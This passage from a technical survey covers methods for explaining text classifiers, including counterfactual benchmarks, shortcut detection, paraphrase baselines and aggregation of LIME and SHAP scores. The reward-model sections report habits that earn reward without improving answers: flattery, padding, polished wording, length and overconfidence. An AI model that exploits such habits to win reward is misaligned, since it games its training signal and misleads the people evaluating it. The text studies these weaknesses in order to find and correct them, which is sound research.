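The reviews are short, with only four features, and the edited versions show how people edit, which may not be how the text would have turned out if the world had been different. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, therefore wrote the causal model themselves and had a language model turn its values into text. They made three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

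- *Workplace violence*: an interview with a nurse, from which a classifier predicts no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. The features are gender, age, race, department, licence, seniority and years of service.
- *Disease detection*: a post on a medical forum, from which a classifier predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The features are seven symptoms, and the disease causes them.
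- *CV screening*: an applicant's personal statement, which a classifier places in one of three grades. The features include race, gender, age, education and work experience.

An equation determines each feature from the features that influence it, plus random noise. A nurse's department, for example, is

department = round( 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise )

Gender is coded as 1 for men and 0 for women, race is coded from 0 to 3, and the departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2), and emergency (3). GPT-4o then writes the interview using the nurse's values, a *template* that fixes the order of the questions, and a *persona* with a few facts about the nurse's life.

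To produce a counterfactual text, the program keeps the noise, template and persona, changes one feature, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with randomness switched off. One published example is James, an African American man (race 0) who works in psychiatry. If his noise was 0.7, his department is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry). Changing his gender to female lowers the sum to 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the new interview is with a woman in intensive care. Because the features that depend on the edited one also change, the effects in LIBERTy are total effects.

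Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found 94% of the intended values, but only 85% in the CV data. They rated the plausibility of the counterfactual versions 4.4 out of 5 on average.

### How well do explanations predict the effects?

Toker and colleagues used about 3,200 pairs of texts to test eight explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated data, and prompted Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning them.

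Two measures are used to score the methods. *Error distance* is how far the predicted shifts are from the real ones, averaged over three kinds of distance, with zero as a perfect score. *Order-faithfulness* is the share of pairs of changes, over all labels, that a method ranks in the correct order. If changing a nurse's gender raises the probability of "physical violence" by 0.30 and changing her age raises it by 0.10, an explanation with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has the order right although both numbers are wrong. Guessing would get at most about half of the pairs right.

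| How the method estimates the effect of a change | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finds similar texts with the new value, using a model fine-tuned for the task to judge similarity | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Finds texts whose other features are similar | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Finds texts with a similar general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Has a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erases the feature from the classifier's internal representation (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

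The best methods compare *existing* texts, as a global contrastive explanation does, provided that the texts are alike in other respects. The leading method uses a fine-tuned DeBERTa model to judge similarity, but its advantage was uneven. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. On the CV data, editing by a language model predicted GPT-4o's behaviour better, with an error of 0.43 against 0.50.

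Editing had been the best approach on the restaurant reviews, but it did poorly on average here. Toker and colleagues argue that it did well earlier because language models edit much as people do, and human edits were the standard. But the standard has also changed from direct effects to total effects. The editing model had to predict what else would be different about a nurse if her gender were different, without being given the causal model that determined those differences. Its failure to do so doesn't make edited texts a bad way to test whether a classifier responds to gender itself. The choice of prompt may also have slightly worsened its result. Toker and colleagues say they used the prompt that did best in a trial, but another prompt has a lower error in their table (0.54 against 0.57).

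For global explanations, each method ranked the features by their average effects, and its score was the share of feature pairs it put in the right order. The leading method scored 84% on average, and editing by a language model scored 62%. ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among features much as SHAP does among words, scored 41%, worse than a random order. For the Qwen model and the violence data, the three most important features were gender, department and age, but the leading method's top three included seniority instead of department.

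### Are some models blind to race and gender?

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model responds to each feature. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute shifts in probability over all labels, for a score between 0 (no change) and 2 (all the probability moves to other labels). On the CV data, the fine-tuned models scored 0.52 to 0.74 for race, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 0.37. For gender, the fine-tuned models scored 0.36 to 0.43, GPT-4o 0.21 and Llama 0.28. Toker and colleagues believe that the developers of GPT-4o and Llama deliberately reduced this sensitivity in the later stages of training.

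This may be true, but the data allow other explanations. The fine-tuned models were trained on texts in which race and gender influenced the outcome, through relations that Toker and colleagues had written into the equations. GPT-4o and Llama had no access to these relations. Llama also scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven features of the violence data, including seniority and type of licence, so it wasn't avoiding demographic features in particular.

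GPT-4o is an exception in the violence data. It scored 0.72 for race, more than any other model and more than the 0.48 that the equations imply. Race also influences a nurse's department in this dataset, and department had by far the strongest effect on GPT-4o (1.20). Moving race from code 0 to code 3 adds 1.2 to the department formula, or about one department. GPT-4o may have responded partly to department rather than race, and a total effect can't separate the two. An auditor would need more texts, where race changes but department doesn't.

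### From a proposed rule to a confirmed shortcut

LIBERTy starts with features that its creators chose. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that proposes its own features and then tests whether a classifier uses them. The program looks for *shortcuts*, superficial patterns that correlate with a label but are unrelated to the task.

A language model reads batches of training texts, without their labels, and suggests patterns. It has to write each one as a rule that a computer can execute, such as "the second sentence contains 'never' or 'no'". A second language model checks the rules against examples and sends faulty ones back for repair. The program then removes near-duplicate rules and applies the rest to 5,000 texts.

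The statistical screening resembles the other searches for features, but uses the *correct* labels. It tests every pairing of a rule and a label on one part of the data with Fisher's exact test, which compares counts in a two-by-two table. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and repeats the test on the other part of the data for the pairings that are still significant. A pairing that passes both tests is an association in the data, which the classifier may or may not have learned.

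The next step is therefore to examine texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. Suppose "never" is associated with "contradiction". If the classifier answers "contradiction" unusually often for texts that contain "never" but are not contradictions, it may be relying on the word.

Finally, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and another company's model judges whether the meaning still supports the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted edit, the program records

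Δp = p( label | edited text ) − p( label | original text )

where "label" is the one that goes with the pattern. It counts a feature as confirmed if removing it lowers this probability by more than a small minimum on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on natural language inference, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The screening left ten features, including three versions of word overlap and one for negation. The edits confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the results were the same in three training runs. The three that only BERT used were patterns for "contradiction". Correlations in the training data could not have revealed this difference, because both models learned from the same data. The tenth feature, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied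 the odds of its label by ten in that data, but neither model relied on it.

Ten features passed the screening for a classifier of toxic comments. Six of them contained words for identities, a pattern that worries auditors of such filters. When the edits removed all the features present in a comment at once, all ten were confirmed on both models. When each edit had to remove one feature and keep the others, nine were confirmed on BERT.

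In each of two collections of film reviews, the program found ten strongly associated words or phrases. Thirteen of these twenty occurred often enough to test on BERT, and the edits confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava call this the correct result, because words of praise are the substance of the task rather than a shortcut. But the result follows largely from the rule that an edit must preserve the label. Replacing "wonderful" with "superb" removes the word but keeps the praise, so a shift near zero shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular word. Joyful words as a group may still affect a sentiment classifier, and to measure that effect, an analyst has to allow edits that change the sentiment.

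Because the program relies on rules, it also can't find features such as irony or a change of topic, which can't be expressed as a simple test on the text. When it removes several features together, the shift in the classifier's output measures their combined effect, so it can overstate what each one contributes.

### Would any edit have done the same?

Sometimes a model's output changes only because the wording changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 descriptions of patients to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

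They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one. The harmless edit should be about the same size, because larger paraphrases have larger effects. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. For each text, the analyst then calculates

(distance between outputs after the targeted edit) − (distance after the harmless edit)

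and tests whether the average is above zero.

Yang and colleagues used this approach to recheck a published finding that two Llama models giving medical advice were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five measured the smaller model's sensitivity to colourful language, not gender. The recheck used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict. Still, the method can detect an effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

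A larger experiment with professional biographies also found a real bias. Changing a biography from male to female lowered a Qwen model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, a highly significant effect. Counting changed labels would have made this bias look negligible, because the swap changed the model's answer less than one percentage point more often than a paraphrase did. The model usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other, so a shift of this size rarely changed its answer.

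How much this objection matters depends on how the shifts are averaged. Suppose harmless edits raise a probability by 0.10 half the time and lower it by 0.10 the other half. The average *absolute* shift is 0.10, but the average signed shift is zero. CaCE and UNMASK's Δp keep the sign, so random reactions to wording tend to cancel. LIBERTy's sensitivity scores ignore the sign, so they don't cancel. Llama's scores are nearly identical for seven different features of a nurse, as one would expect if most of the shift came from rewriting the text.

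### When the editor tidies up

Signs don't help if the unintended changes all shift the classifier's output in the same direction. Language models that rewrite a text often correct its spelling too. If a classifier gives higher scores to correctly spelled comments, adding a joyful word will seem to have a larger effect than it does.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They work with *reward models*, which score the answers that a chat model gives so that developers can train the chat model to give better ones. The same idea applies to classifiers. Let x be a text without the feature, x₁ a rewrite that adds it, and x₁₀ a rewrite of x₁ that takes it out again. Instead of f(x₁) − f(x), the method calculates

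f(x₁) − f(x₁₀)

Suppose a classifier gives a badly spelled comment a 0.30 probability of being "positive". A rewrite that adds a joyful word also fixes the spelling, and the probability rises to 0.60. Removing the joyful word but keeping the corrected spelling gives 0.45. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the joyful word has an effect of 0.30, whereas comparing the two correctly spelled texts gives 0.15.

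Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many texts is right under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score must add to the other effects without interacting with them. Spelling corrections probably meet the first condition. Changes in length often don't, because adding a joyful phrase makes a comment longer and removing one makes it shorter, so the result still includes an effect of length. The second condition is doubtful when the score is a probability close to 0 or 1, because it can't go past those limits.

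They also separate the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it from the effect of adding it to texts that don't. The two effects can differ considerably, for example if one joyful word is enough to change a classifier's prediction and further ones make no difference. An analyst who edits in only one direction should say which.

### Why a reward model prefers one answer

A reward model's scores mean little on their own, but comparing its scores for two answers to the same question shows which one it prefers. This makes the model a classifier with two labels, so one can ask why it prefers answer A to answer B, the foil. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question using 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to make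 it worse and the rejected answer to make it better. A rewrite that reversed the model's preference was called a *counterfactual*, and one that left it unchanged was called a *semifactual*.

The researchers got a global explanation by calculating the share of comparisons in which changing an attribute reversed the preference. They applied the same rewrites to three reward models. One had been trained on a dataset about harmful requests, and it stood out on that dataset because its preferences reversed most often when a rewrite made the preferred answer more harmful, less sensitive or less neutral, or made it answer a question it had avoided. The researchers knew how this model had been trained, so this is decent evidence that the method works.

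The rewrites also revealed faults in the same model. For a question about betting on dog fights, it gave the preferred answer, a refusal, a higher reward when the answer was rewritten to be disrespectful to the user. It also gave the rejected answer a higher reward when GPT-4o added details on how to spot a winning dog.

One weakness of the share of reversals is that it depends on how close the two answers' scores were to begin with. A rewrite that lowers a score by 0.2 reverses a preference of 2.0 over 1.9, but not one of 2.0 over 0.5. On one dataset, one of the models was much more sensitive to improvements in *every* attribute of the rejected answer, which might only mean that it gave the two answers similar scores. Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare the rewrites with harmless ones.

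A fixed list of attributes can also miss what a reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose specific behaviours, such as restating the user's situation before answering. A program adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The first edit should raise the answer's reward, and the second should lower it. Proposals that pass both tests are used to train the language model further.

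With one target model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of the attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list. If irrelevant edits moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both. The trained explainer is well above chance, but more than half of its proposals still fail at least one test.

He and colleagues then grouped the explanations of many single comparisons into general patterns. One reward model favoured direct answers and clear steps, which are virtues, but also friendly and validating language. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six habits that could earn reward without improving an answer, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Retraining the model on examples that penalised these habits raised its score on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2% to 78.7%.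 Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 76.2%, so targeting the habits accounts for less than a third of the gain.

These weaknesses are common. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on these problems. The models also favoured the styles of particular chat models and were biased by the order of the answers.

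Some of these preferences may come from the data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of UNMASK on a collection of preferred and rejected answers that researchers use to evaluate reward models. In the part about safety, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of its associated label by 161. In another part, nine of the ten strongest features of rejected answers concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In a part that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features survived. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model here or edit any answers, so these are patterns a reward model *could* learn. Finding out whether a particular model has learned them would require the second half of UNMASK.

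## How global analyses differ from explanations of single decisions

If adding a joyful word to one comment raises the probability of "positive", we learn something about how the classifier treats that comment. We can learn about its overall behaviour by averaging the effect of the same edit over thousands of comments. Some global explanations are built from local ones in this way, but the result depends on how the analyst combines them, and the combination can hide effects that are obvious in each text.

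### One classifier, two explanations

An analyst could use LIME to explain why Robeer and colleagues' classifier gave the comment "Happy Birthday to you too!!" its label, and a causal graph to describe the classifier's behaviour on all 5,027 test comments.

| | LIME on one comment | Causal graph of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did this comment get the label "positive"? | What sets comments labelled "positive" apart from the rest? |
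| Unit | The words of the comment | Named properties of every comment, such as the number of joy words |
| Evidence | The classifier's outputs for about 1,000 altered copies | One recorded label and 24 measured features per comment |
| What can go wrong | Scores vary between runs; the copies don't resemble real comments; readers apply the result to other comments | A confounder passes for a cause; opposite effects cancel out; the list lacks the feature that matters |

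LIME's evidence is stronger in one respect, because LIME changes the text and records how the classifier's output changes, whereas the graph relies on texts as people wrote them. But LIME only works if the analyst can run the classifier on new inputs, and explaining every test comment this way would take about five million runs. The graph needs only the labels the classifier has already given, so, as Sani and colleagues point out, an auditor can examine a proprietary model from its predictions alone. However, someone has to collect thousands of texts and measure the features, while LIME can start from a single text and no list of features.

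### What is it about the highlighted part?

Sani and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP, with default settings, on the same kinds of bird and X-ray classifiers that they had explained with causal graphs, and published a few representative images. LIME scores patches of similar pixels, and SHAP scores individual pixels. For the birds, both methods mostly highlighted the bird, as one would expect for any working classifier, but the highlighting didn't separate the wing's shape from its pattern. In the X-rays, both methods highlighted large areas of lung. Fluid around the lung and air around it (pneumothorax) are different problems, but they can affect the same area.

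Words have the same problem. Suppose LIME gives high scores to "Happy" and "Birthday" in the comment above. The classifier may be responding to words associated with joy, to the mention of a birthday, or to a stock greeting. The comment contains all three, so deleting words from it cannot fully separate them. Other comments can help, such as "My birthday is in March", which mentions a birthday without joy, and "So glad you made it", which expresses joy without mentioning a birthday.

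Properties of the whole text are even harder to recognise. For example, a classifier's output might depend only on the number of words and be 0.6 above the base value for a 20-word comment. SHAP treats interchangeable words alike, so it would give each word a score of 0.03. These scores are correct, but a reader would see 20 equally unimportant words and probably wouldn't think of length. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images, where the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

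Sani and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP were largely uninformative for their purposes. The comparison is a little unfair because their graph had 26 attributes from human annotations, including wing shape and wing pattern, while LIME and SHAP had only pixels. A local method with access to the same attributes might have distinguished between them. The comparison also doesn't show that the graph's more specific answer was right, because nobody knew which attributes the network used.

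### Scope and vocabulary are separate choices

The bird example mixes two differences. One is *scope*, meaning whether the explanation covers one input or many. The other is *vocabulary*, meaning whether it refers to raw parts of the input or to named features. An analyst can combine them freely:

| | Words | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| One text | "Nice" raised the probability of "positive" for this comment | The thanks at the end raised the probability of "positive" for this comment |
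| Many texts | "Nice" is one of the words that most often raise it | Comments that thank someone are more often labelled "positive" |

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) presents UnCLE, a method that gives local explanations in terms of named concepts. To explain a classifier's decision on a film review, UnCLE first has a language model list four concepts that a professional critic might consider. DeepSeek-V3 then writes new versions of the review in which some concepts are present and others absent. LIME then runs as usual, except that it assigns each weight to a concept instead of a word. Liu and colleagues also adapted Kernel SHAP and two rule-based methods. Using concepts raised the four methods' fidelity by 56.8% on average across text, image and mixed tasks.

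On four text datasets, between 95% and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites met the requirements for the concepts. But this check doesn't rule out other changes, so an unintended change in style could still affect the weights.

Liu and colleagues chose local explanations because they consider global ones intractable for complex models. This is a good objection to attempts to describe a neural network completely. But a global contrastive explanation only identifies a few features that separate the labels, and leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

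Contrastive explanations of single texts can also use named features. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for a small edit that changes the classifier's label. The search favours edits that clearly add or remove one or a few of 42 topics, and the program reports those topics along with the edited text. For example, a news classifier gave the headline "New Human Species Discovered" the label "sci-tech". Replacing "Discovered" with "influenza" changed the label to "world", and the program reported that the edit added the topic medicine and removed the topic cryptography.

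Medicine makes sense, but the original headline had nothing to do with cryptography. The topics come from separate classifiers, which also make mistakes. The explanation also doesn't show that the change of topic caused the change of label, because the program edits words and only then measures the topics. Even so, in two studies with 75 participants in total, people rated explanations with topics higher than those produced without them.

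### Choosing a few texts to show

If local explanations are useful, one way to describe the whole classifier is to show several of them. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person will read only a limited number, so their program has to choose texts whose explanations cover many important words without repeating one another. For a set of texts V, it calculates

coverage(V) = Σ I(j)

where the sum includes every word j that appears in the explanation of at least one text in V. I(j) is the word's global importance:

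I(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| )

Here W(i, j) is LIME's score for word j in text i, and the sum runs over all the texts. The program builds the set by repeatedly adding the text that increases coverage most. This may not find the best set, but the set's coverage is always at least 63% of the best possible.

To test the selection, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, after removing many accidental clues such as header words. It did worse than the original on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but better on web pages about the two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%). Participants saw six posts, each with an explanation of up to six words from each classifier, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when the program had selected the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

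In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning marked words that the original classifier should ignore. After three rounds, those who saw selected posts had removed 200 words on average, and those who saw random posts had removed 157. The retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, especially when people had seen selected posts. This is good evidence that a few local explanations can expose a widespread fault, but a fault that affects one text in 200 is much less likely to appear among six examples.

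### Three ways to pool the scores

The importance formula has a life of its own, because an analyst can also use it to rank words for the whole classifier. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested whether such a ranking identifies the words that matter most. They compared three formulas:

- *Global LIME importance* is the formula above.
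- *Average importance* is the sum of a word's absolute scores divided by the number of texts in which it has a score.
- *Homogeneity-weighted importance* multiplies global LIME importance by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 if the word's scores are concentrated in texts with one predicted label and close to 0 if they are spread evenly over all the labels.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a classifier has sorted 2,000 posts into 20 topics, with 100 posts in each:

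| Word | Where it occurs | LIME score each time | Global LIME importance | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | All 2,000 posts | 0.04 | 8.9 | 0.04 | 0 |
| "goalie" | 30 posts on hockey | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| "zamboni" | 1 post on hockey | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Each formula ranks a different word first: the most common word, the rarest word and, with homogeneity weighting, "goalie", which most people would consider the best answer here. Homogeneity weighting works much like a one-versus-rest contrast because it rewards words associated with one label, so it can undervalue a word that separates ten of the topics from the other ten.

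Van der Linden and colleagues used two neural networks, one that classified 3,000 short review sentences as positive or negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Their accuracies were about 85% and 75%. After explaining the predictions on a test set with LIME, the researchers ranked the words by each formula. They then deleted words from each text in the order of the ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The score after up to K deletions is

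( 1 / (K + 1) ) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x with the top k words deleted) ]

where k runs from 0 to K, and the result is an average over all the texts. For example, if the probability is 0.9 at first, 0.6 after one deletion and 0.5 after two, the score for K = 2 is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or 0.23. A good ranking produces a large drop early on.

Deleting words in order of global LIME importance scored only slightly higher than deleting random words, for up to 20 deletions per review sentence and 50 per newsgroup post. The first few deletions were no more effective than random ones, so the ranking failed for its top words, which matter most. The other two formulas did clearly better. Averaging did slightly better on the reviews, and homogeneity weighting did better on the newsgroups, perhaps because it accounts for many labels.

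This result casts doubt on the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues use to select texts, even though their selection beat random choice. Their limit of six words per explanation may have kept most common words out. The result doesn't show that LIME's individual scores were wrong, because all three rankings used the same scores. The evidence is also limited to two networks, and deleting dozens of words produces texts that no one would write.

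### When half the effects point the other way

All three formulas ignore the sign of a word's score, so they can't show whether the word counts for or against a label. Keeping the sign creates another problem.

Suppose half the reviews in a collection are about films and half are about cars. Calling something "unpredictable" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.3 for a film and lowers it by 0.3 for a car. The average effect is

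½ × 0.3 + ½ × (−0.3) = 0

The feature raises the output for every film review and lowers it for every car review, so its effects cancel out in the average. An analyst who reports only this average will wrongly say that the feature makes no difference. The average absolute effect, 0.3, shows that the feature matters but not how, so a useful explanation gives the direction of the effect for films and cars separately.

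A causal graph can also hide effects that cancel out. If half of all film reviews and half of all car reviews are otherwise "positive", and the feature is equally common in both, then the feature and the label are independent in the whole collection, and FCI would delete the edge between them before comparing film reviews with one another. Ten local explanations could reveal the pattern. An analyst can guard against cancellation by plotting the individual effects, not just their average, and by looking for a second feature that separates the positive effects from the negative ones.

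### Keeping several explanations instead of one average

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, avoid averaging by keeping a small selection of the local models themselves. A linear model that LIME fits to one text can also make predictions for others. Their program generates hundreds of local models, tests each on every item in the data, and looks for a few that work well together. One of its aims is to maximise

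coverage = share of items for which at least one chosen model has an error of at most ε

For many problems, as few as five local models imitated the black box faithfully. In the example with films and cars, two might be enough, one with a positive weight for "unpredictable" and one with a negative weight.

The program matches each item to whichever model fits it best, which requires the black box's output. Coverage can therefore overstate how much the models explain. If the outputs were just the labels "positive" and "negative", the rules "always positive" and "always negative" would together cover every text and explain nothing. A reader also needs to know when each model applies. For example, an analyst could use named features to train a small decision tree that predicts which of the chosen models fits a text.

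*Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) combines local explanations by turning each one into a feature. The method starts with two altered versions of each case. A *pertinent positive* keeps as little as possible of what is distinctive about the case while still getting the same label. A *pertinent negative* has a few changes that give it a different label.

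The original work used tables of numbers and left text for later, but the idea also applies to word counts. Suppose a comment has three joyful words, no angry ones and the label "positive". One joyful word would have been enough for that label, and adding two angry words would have changed it. These two facts give the rule "at least one joyful word and fewer than two angry words". The program rounds the limits and adds outer bounds so that a rule doesn't extend too far from the case that produced it. It then checks every case against every rule, records the results as ones and zeros in a new table, and trains a small decision tree on that table.

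Pedapati and colleagues counted a case as a success only if the tree gave both the original case and its pertinent positive the black box's label for the original, and gave the pertinent negative a different label. On the four datasets for which they had both kinds of altered case, an ordinary surrogate tree succeeded on 5% to 34% of cases, and their method succeeded on 7% to 50%. Their method's accuracy on the correct labels stayed within about two percentage points of a tree trained on the original data.

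The low figures matter more than the improvement because a surrogate can match a classifier's outputs reasonably well on real cases and still mispredict them when those cases are changed slightly. Ordinary fidelity doesn't test this. The new features were also hard to read. For a dataset of astronomical observations, each of the top four features combined nine measurements with upper and lower limits.

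### Global over which texts?

A global explanation describes behaviour over some population of texts. Koriche and Bounia, for example, define global relevance as an average over inputs drawn from a given distribution. If 80% of the reviews were about films and 20% about cars, the average effect of "unpredictable" would be 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.18 instead of zero, even though the classifier is the same.

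Therapy, a program presented in *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong* (Chaffin and Delaunay, 2023), needs no existing texts because it generates its own. It was designed for cases where the data are confidential or missing. Therapy uses the classifier to guide a small language model as it writes. Before adding each token, the program tries several continuations, runs the classifier on the completed texts, and picks the token that led to the highest probability of the desired label. After generating 3,000 texts for each label, it trains a logistic regression to predict the label from the words and uses the regression's weights as the explanation.

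Chaffin and Delaunay tested Therapy on classifiers that were themselves logistic regressions, so they knew how much each word really counted. One classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. For comparison, they gave LIME and SHAP 500 texts, either from the right collection or from the other one. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the labels (1 would be a perfect match in order):

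| Method | Amazon classifier | News classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, right texts | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| SHAP, texts from the other collection | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| LIME, right texts | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| LIME, texts from the other collection | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Therapy | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| The language model without steering | 0.40 | 0.26 |

For the same classifier, SHAP gave the best explanation with the right texts and a nearly useless one with the wrong texts. LIME shows the same drop for the Amazon classifier, but its result for the news classifier was poor even with the right texts. The comparison with Therapy is rough, because the published p-values imply that the scores for LIME and SHAP are based on about 50 words per label and those for Therapy on more than 100.

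Therapy still needs a population of texts, but it uses whatever the language model tends to write instead of a collection of real texts. Chaffin and Delaunay advise choosing a model close to the classifier's intended domain. The steering changes the population again by favouring texts that the classifier labels with confidence, which Chaffin and Delaunay describe as stereotypical. These texts are good for discovering which features the classifier associates with a label, but they are a poor guide to how often a feature affects the classification of real comments, many of which are borderline.

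### What people make of each kind

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of local and global explanations of text. They trained a classifier on 40,000 film reviews and recruited 42 people online to classify reviews as positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. Participants also rated four explanations for one review and chose the one they trusted most for another.

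| Explanation | Scope | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Most trusted (39 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: word weights | Global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree: rules | Global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors: a rule for similar texts | Between local and global | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME: word weights | Local | 2.55 | 2 |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that global explanations are more satisfying and trustworthy than explanations of single decisions, but less practical. They measured practicality by how quickly people classified a review when given an explanation as a hint. Anchors helped most, and rules generally helped more than word weights, so the format of an explanation mattered as well as its scope.

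The trust ratings are limited evidence, because people may have trusted the explanation that sounded most sensible, whether or not it matched the classifier. Participants explained their choices by saying, for instance, that the words were related to films. LIME can only use words from the review in question, and some of these look odd, whereas a global list can contain the most typical words of praise. In this case the logistic regression did match the classifier, agreeing with 99% of its predictions, but the classifier was also a linear model that adds up word weights. A surrogate this simple would probably do worse on a neural network.

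The tasks also favoured local explanations on speed, since every question concerned a single review. Participants did not have to predict how the classifier would behave on new texts or find a fault in it. In an experiment with photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues did ask people to judge a whole model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Local explanations were enough to reveal this fault, but it was simple and affected almost every image.

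More recent work suggests that the value of a global explanation depends on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that global explanations improved understanding and reduced excessive trust in some studies, but only added to the workload in others. They helped with tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend, where users wanted to know how each variable affected the outcome. People working with text seldom asked for them, because they could read the text and judge for themselves. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law, some participants found a global SHAP explanation completely unhelpful for understanding a decision, while most found a local one helpful to some degree. A feature's average importance over many people does little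 to explain why one of them got a particular answer.

### Which audit questions need which kind

An auditor can usually tell which kind of explanation to use from what the answer has to cover:

| Question | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter remove my comment? | Local: small edits to that comment that would reverse the decision |
| Does the filter treat comments that mention a disability more harshly? | Global: rates among otherwise similar comments, then the average effect of edits |
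| Will the classifier work on another website? | Global, using texts from that website |
| Does it rely on something nobody has thought of? | Local explanations of varied texts, followed by a global test of what they suggest |
| What changed after retraining? | Global: a comparison of the labels from both versions |

A single edited text can prove that a feature *can* change a label, as the photograph of the hand and the thermometer did for skin colour, but it can't show how often this happens. Sani and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers studied a commercial skin cancer detection program using the same images with and without violet highlighting. They found that the highlighting significantly affected how likely the program was to classify a lesion as cancerous. Each pair of images helps explain one decision, and comparing all the pairs shows how highlighting affects the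 program's decisions overall.

Suppose a user reports that a toxicity filter removed the comment "My deaf brother loved this film" but accepts it without the word "deaf". An auditor can then take mentions of a disability as a candidate feature and test it on thousands of comments. If the filter flags comments with such a mention more often than similar comments without one, and removing the mention lowers the probability of "toxic" on average, the fault is general. If the effect appears only in this comment, the auditor should look for what else is unusual about it. If the effect is strong in some comments and reversed in others, the auditor should report those groups separately.
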